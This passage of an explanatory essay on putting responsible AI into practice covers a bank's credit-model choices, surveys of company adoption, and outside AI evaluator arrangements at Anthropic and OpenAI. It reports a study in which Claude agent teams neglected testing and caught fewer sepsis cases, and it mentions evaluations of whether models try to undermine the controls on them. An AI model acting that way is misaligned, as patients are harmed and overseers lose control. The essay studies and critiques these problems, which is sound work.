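| Three-feature formula | Yes | 4.5 | 0.3 | 50% | 0.71 |
| Neural network with SHAP | No | 5.8 | 1.4 | 58% | 0.77 |
| Additive model with postcodes | Yes | 5.2 | 0.4 | 51% | 0.75 |
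| Additive model with local unemployment instead of postcodes | Yes | 3.6 | 0.5 | 51% | 0.74 |
| The same model trained with privacy noise | Yes | 4.4 | 0.9 | 50% | 0.72 |

All five candidates are *Pareto-optimal*, meaning that switching from any of them to another makes at least one column worse. Cresswell suggests that researchers use optimisation software to search for better sets of such models. Somebody would still have to choose from the set, and here the choice is based on the pass marks, all of which only the additive model with local unemployment meets.

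Replacing postcodes lowered that model's AUC by 0.01 and narrowed the gap by 1.6 points. Privacy noise would have reduced membership inference by one point, from a level already close to guessing, but the model would have broken the limits for the gap and the AUC. The bank rejects the noise and restricts who can query the model instead. It also rejects adversarial training, since checking payslips is a better defence against invented incomes. It doesn't let a language model write the refusal letters either, because a fixed template can list the real contributions to the decision without embellishment.

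Before launch, 40 loan officers judge old applications with and without the model's graphs. Some of the applications contain planted errors. If the officers miss more errors when they can see the graphs, the bank changes the display and repeats the trial.

After launch, the bank compares predictions with events. Suppose the model predicts 100 defaults among 1,000 new loans. If it is right and borrowers default independently, the actual number will have a standard deviation of

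√(1,000 × 0.1 × 0.9) ≈ 9.5

An alarm set at 120 defaults will go off by chance for about 2% of such batches. If a recession raises the true default rate to 13%, the alarm will go off about 84% of the time. Real default counts would vary more, because borrowers tend to default at the same time. Two years is too long to wait, so the bank sets a similar alarm for borrowers who miss one of their first three payments. When an alarm goes off, the chief risk officer has a week to stop the model or explain in writing why it should continue.

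### How many companies do anything like this?

Few companies seem to go this far. Tollon and Vallor report that only half of 24 technology firms had taken concrete steps. Their figure comes from *Companies Committed to Responsible AI* (de Laat, 2021), for which de Laat searched the web for what AI companies had done about their published principles. The figure matches only one of de Laat's counts, in which 12 of the 24 firms had produced no training, guidance or software for responsible AI. On governance, 14 had reported no concrete step, two had only made their teams more diverse, and eight had set up an ethics committee or something similar. The firms ranged in size from Amazon to the emotion-recognition company Affectiva.

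Google, Microsoft and IBM had done far more than the others, especially by publishing free software for measuring bias and explaining models. De Laat concludes that they were not merely *ethics-washing*, or putting on a show of ethics for their own benefit. That seems fair for the software, though releasing a fairness tool doesn't show that a company uses it on its own products. None of the three had a standing group of outside ethics advisers at the time. The study also relied on what companies chose to make public, so it would miss work that a firm kept private and would count a committee even if it never stopped anything.

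More recently, *Doing versus saying*, a study of large global firms, found that their efforts were scattered and that only a small minority had put responsible AI into practice extensively. RAi UK's *Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2025) draws on several research programmes and a workshop with people from industry and government. It reports that general-purpose toolkits often fail to meet the certification needs of high-stakes sectors, that audits cost too much for many small firms, and that organisations deploy many systems without a clear plan for monitoring them. The report relies on the judgement of experienced people and doesn't measure how common each problem is.

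Sadek, Kallina and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges of responsible AI in practice*, identified five problems with applying responsible AI principles. They started with 466 search results and kept only clearly defined problems that at least ten sources mentioned. The principles are too abstract to act on, they conflict with one another, and progress on them is hard to measure. The work is also split among many teams, and nobody inside the company pushes for the principles or is accountable for them.

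The last two problems are organisational, and no explanation method or privacy technique will solve them. An engineer whose manager rewards speed and accuracy has a reason to skip a fairness test. Someone who cleans data in another country may never hear that the test exists. Sadek and colleagues describe employees who regard responsible AI as "someone else's" task. They also write that AI has too many uses for any "silver bullet" to work. They want the people a system affects to help decide what a principle such as fairness means in each case.

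More guidance won't necessarily help. Four of the 12 reviews that Reyes-Cruz and colleagues examined describe a proliferation of ethical frameworks, many too general to act on. One notes that having so many makes it harder to choose a suitable one. Yet several of the reviews conclude that better frameworks are needed. Reyes-Cruz and colleagues observe that nobody has defined what would make guidance practical enough, so people rely on recognising it when they see it.

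### Adoption is not the same as less harm

A company can have a committee, a certificate and complete documentation without its customers being any better off. Reyes-Cruz and colleagues conclude that the field has not yet produced evidence that responsible AI brings about the promised changes. They recommend collecting that evidence, which none of the other work described here provides.

By contrast, one of the few experiments, a 2018 study by McNamara and others cited by Sadek and colleagues, gave software engineers and students eleven workplace ethical dilemmas. Reading a professional code of ethics beforehand made virtually no difference to their choices. This is a good reason not to expect much from a document alone. It is weaker evidence about a process that includes tests and a person who can stop deployment, and the participants' choices were hypothetical.

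The evidence for individual repairs is better. Obermeyer and colleagues, for example, made a health program less biased by changing what it predicted. But they were outside researchers who went looking for a problem, so their success doesn't show that a management standard would have led the program's owners to find the bias.

The bank could produce some evidence of its own by introducing the new process for a random half of its loan products. The same outside reviewers could then check a sample of refusals from each half, without being told which half each refusal came from. The number of complaints would be a poor measure, since they might rise because the new process made it easier to complain.

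### Naming a safety lead

Researchers have measured how one part of such a process, assigning responsibility, affects results, though with AI agents instead of employees. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine running on the same model. In each team, one agent acted as project manager and divided the work among eight programmers. The task was to write software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis.

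The agents had two goals that they could not both meet. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and sending one home cost $500, so treating n of the 100 test patients would cost an average of

500 + 35n dollars

Twenty-eight of the patients had sepsis. Catching 27 of them would cost at least $1,445 per patient. The budget allowed only 14 treatments, enough for at most half the cases, so the agents had to decide how much safety to give up.

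Teams of agents caught a smaller share of sepsis cases than single agents did. The gap was 59 percentage points with Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Claude models tested, about 35 points with two other models, and 5 points or less with the remaining two. Agents in teams tended to stick to their own part of the work. They were less likely to run the finished program on real records or to fix problems they noticed.

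A group chat helped somewhat with two of the models, but neither the chat nor having agents review each other's work reliably closed the gap, even when reviewers were told to look for safety problems. Making one programmer the safety lead, with authority to change any file, worked better, though unevenly. Combining a safety lead with a written safety specification from the project manager was the most reliable approach. This combination also did best on a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, but with one model the team still scored 8 points below a single agent.

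Single agents outscored teams on the sepsis task by an average of 24 points across the models. The difference shrank to 4 points once the researchers accounted for whether anyone had tested the whole program, discovered harm and tried to fix it. This supports their explanation that responsibility had become too diffuse. The same behaviours explained much less of the gap in news recommendations.

The safety score is also a flawed guide to good medicine, because software that treated every patient would get full marks. All the agents were versions of Claude, so other models may behave differently, and people even more so. Still, the pattern resembles what Sadek and colleagues describe in companies, and it gives the bank some reason to choose a chief risk officer with real authority rather than a committee that only talks.

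### Letting outsiders in

A chief risk officer works for the bank, so outside evaluators can be more independent. But their reports can only be as informative as their access and publishing rights allow. In autumn 2026, two AI companies gave evaluators different terms.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, would get employee-like access. Anthropic wants its evaluators to be experts and to hold no shares in the company. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company cannot veto the team's conclusions, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that it can require the removal of certain sensitive findings.

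A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations that would work inside the company: METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and the research lab Transluce.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Six people from METR, with more limited arrangements for others | Staff from four organisations |
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Within a scope agreed with each organisation |
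| Publication | No veto, but Anthropic can require some redactions | Independent, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays |

The agreed scopes are fairly narrow. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's internal tests for behaviour such as deception. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine the controls on them. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), safety researchers complain that this falls far short of the "employee level" access Altman had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees that the promise was broken but welcomes the programme because nobody had forced OpenAI to set one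 up.

Restricted access can prevent evaluators from answering a question. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported on 4 December that, according to Apollo, OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, and that Apollo might be unable to reach a definite finding. But Apollo had secured the right to publicly explain the limits of its work. Without such an explanation, readers might take "we found no sign of sabotage" to mean that the evaluators had looked everywhere.

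Publication rights matter for a similar reason. If outsiders write ten reviews of a company and the company blocks the three damning ones, the public sees only seven favourable reviews. METR worked under such a veto when it reviewed part of an Anthropic risk report from August 2026. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, state that Anthropic removed nothing and that their conclusions did not change during Anthropic's review. That is reassuring about this review, but the public would not have seen the statement if Anthropic had used its veto.

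### Who chooses the standard?

This process lets an organisation decide what matters for its own system. Critics can reasonably object that the organisation could then cite context to justify whichever standard is convenient. Tollon and Vallor warn that a company may define responsible AI narrowly enough to suit its own interests. Sadek and colleagues give the example of Meta, which lists "Transparency & Control" among its principles but gave users a button labelled "Why am I seeing this?" instead of full control. Full control would let users avoid the posts that keep them scrolling, which would reduce Meta's advertising income.

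The bank could do something similar with its table. If it set the limit on the gap between groups at 5.5 points after seeing the results, the additive model with postcodes would pass. Having several measures of fairness makes this easier. Suppose an unfair model has a 30% chance of looking acceptable on any one measure. With five independent measures, the chance that it looks acceptable on at least one is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. Real measures overlap, so the true figure would be lower, but a bank that chooses its measure after seeing the results will usually find one that makes the model look acceptable.

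Minimum requirements are one remedy, because they apply whatever the bank says about context. If the law requires true reasons for a refusal, the bank can't decide that its applicants don't need them. But a general requirement, such as an "appropriate" level of accuracy, leaves the choice to the bank, and a specific one can become the most that anyone does. Sadek and colleagues cite a survey in which AI practitioners prioritized the same two principles, privacy and cybersecurity, across twelve very different uses, and both were already legal obligations.

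The bank can also be made to show its reasoning. If it has to date and file its pass marks before testing, it can't quietly change them later. ISO/IEC 42001 works in much the same way by requiring written reasons when an organisation omits a control. But the bank writes the record, so it can still choose a limit that suits it, such as 5.5 points, and file it early. Sadek and colleagues note that organisations usually decide what an impact assessment covers, whose interests count and who may read it, and that staff can end up rushing through it as a checklist.

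An outside reviewer could ask why the limit is 5.5 points and not 2. Such a review is probably the best protection against a poor excuse, if the reviewer has enough access and doesn't depend on the bank for future work. Even then, the reviewer can establish that the gap is 3.6 points but has no special authority to say that 3.6 is fair. Fairness is partly a political question, which is why the refused applicants needed a say in the ranking.

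Reyes-Cruz and colleagues call for a mix of incentives and penalties to prevent superficial adoption. A penalty gives the bank a reason to care about the other safeguards, but only if someone is likely to discover a violation. With a fine of €15 million and a 2% chance of being caught, the expected cost is €300,000, which a bank might accept for a model that earns it an extra €1 million. Penalties can also discourage testing, since a bank that never measures the gap between its groups has no damaging figure in its files. Regulators can reduce that temptation by punishing a failure to test as well as a bad result, but they must then be able to recognise tests designed to find nothing.
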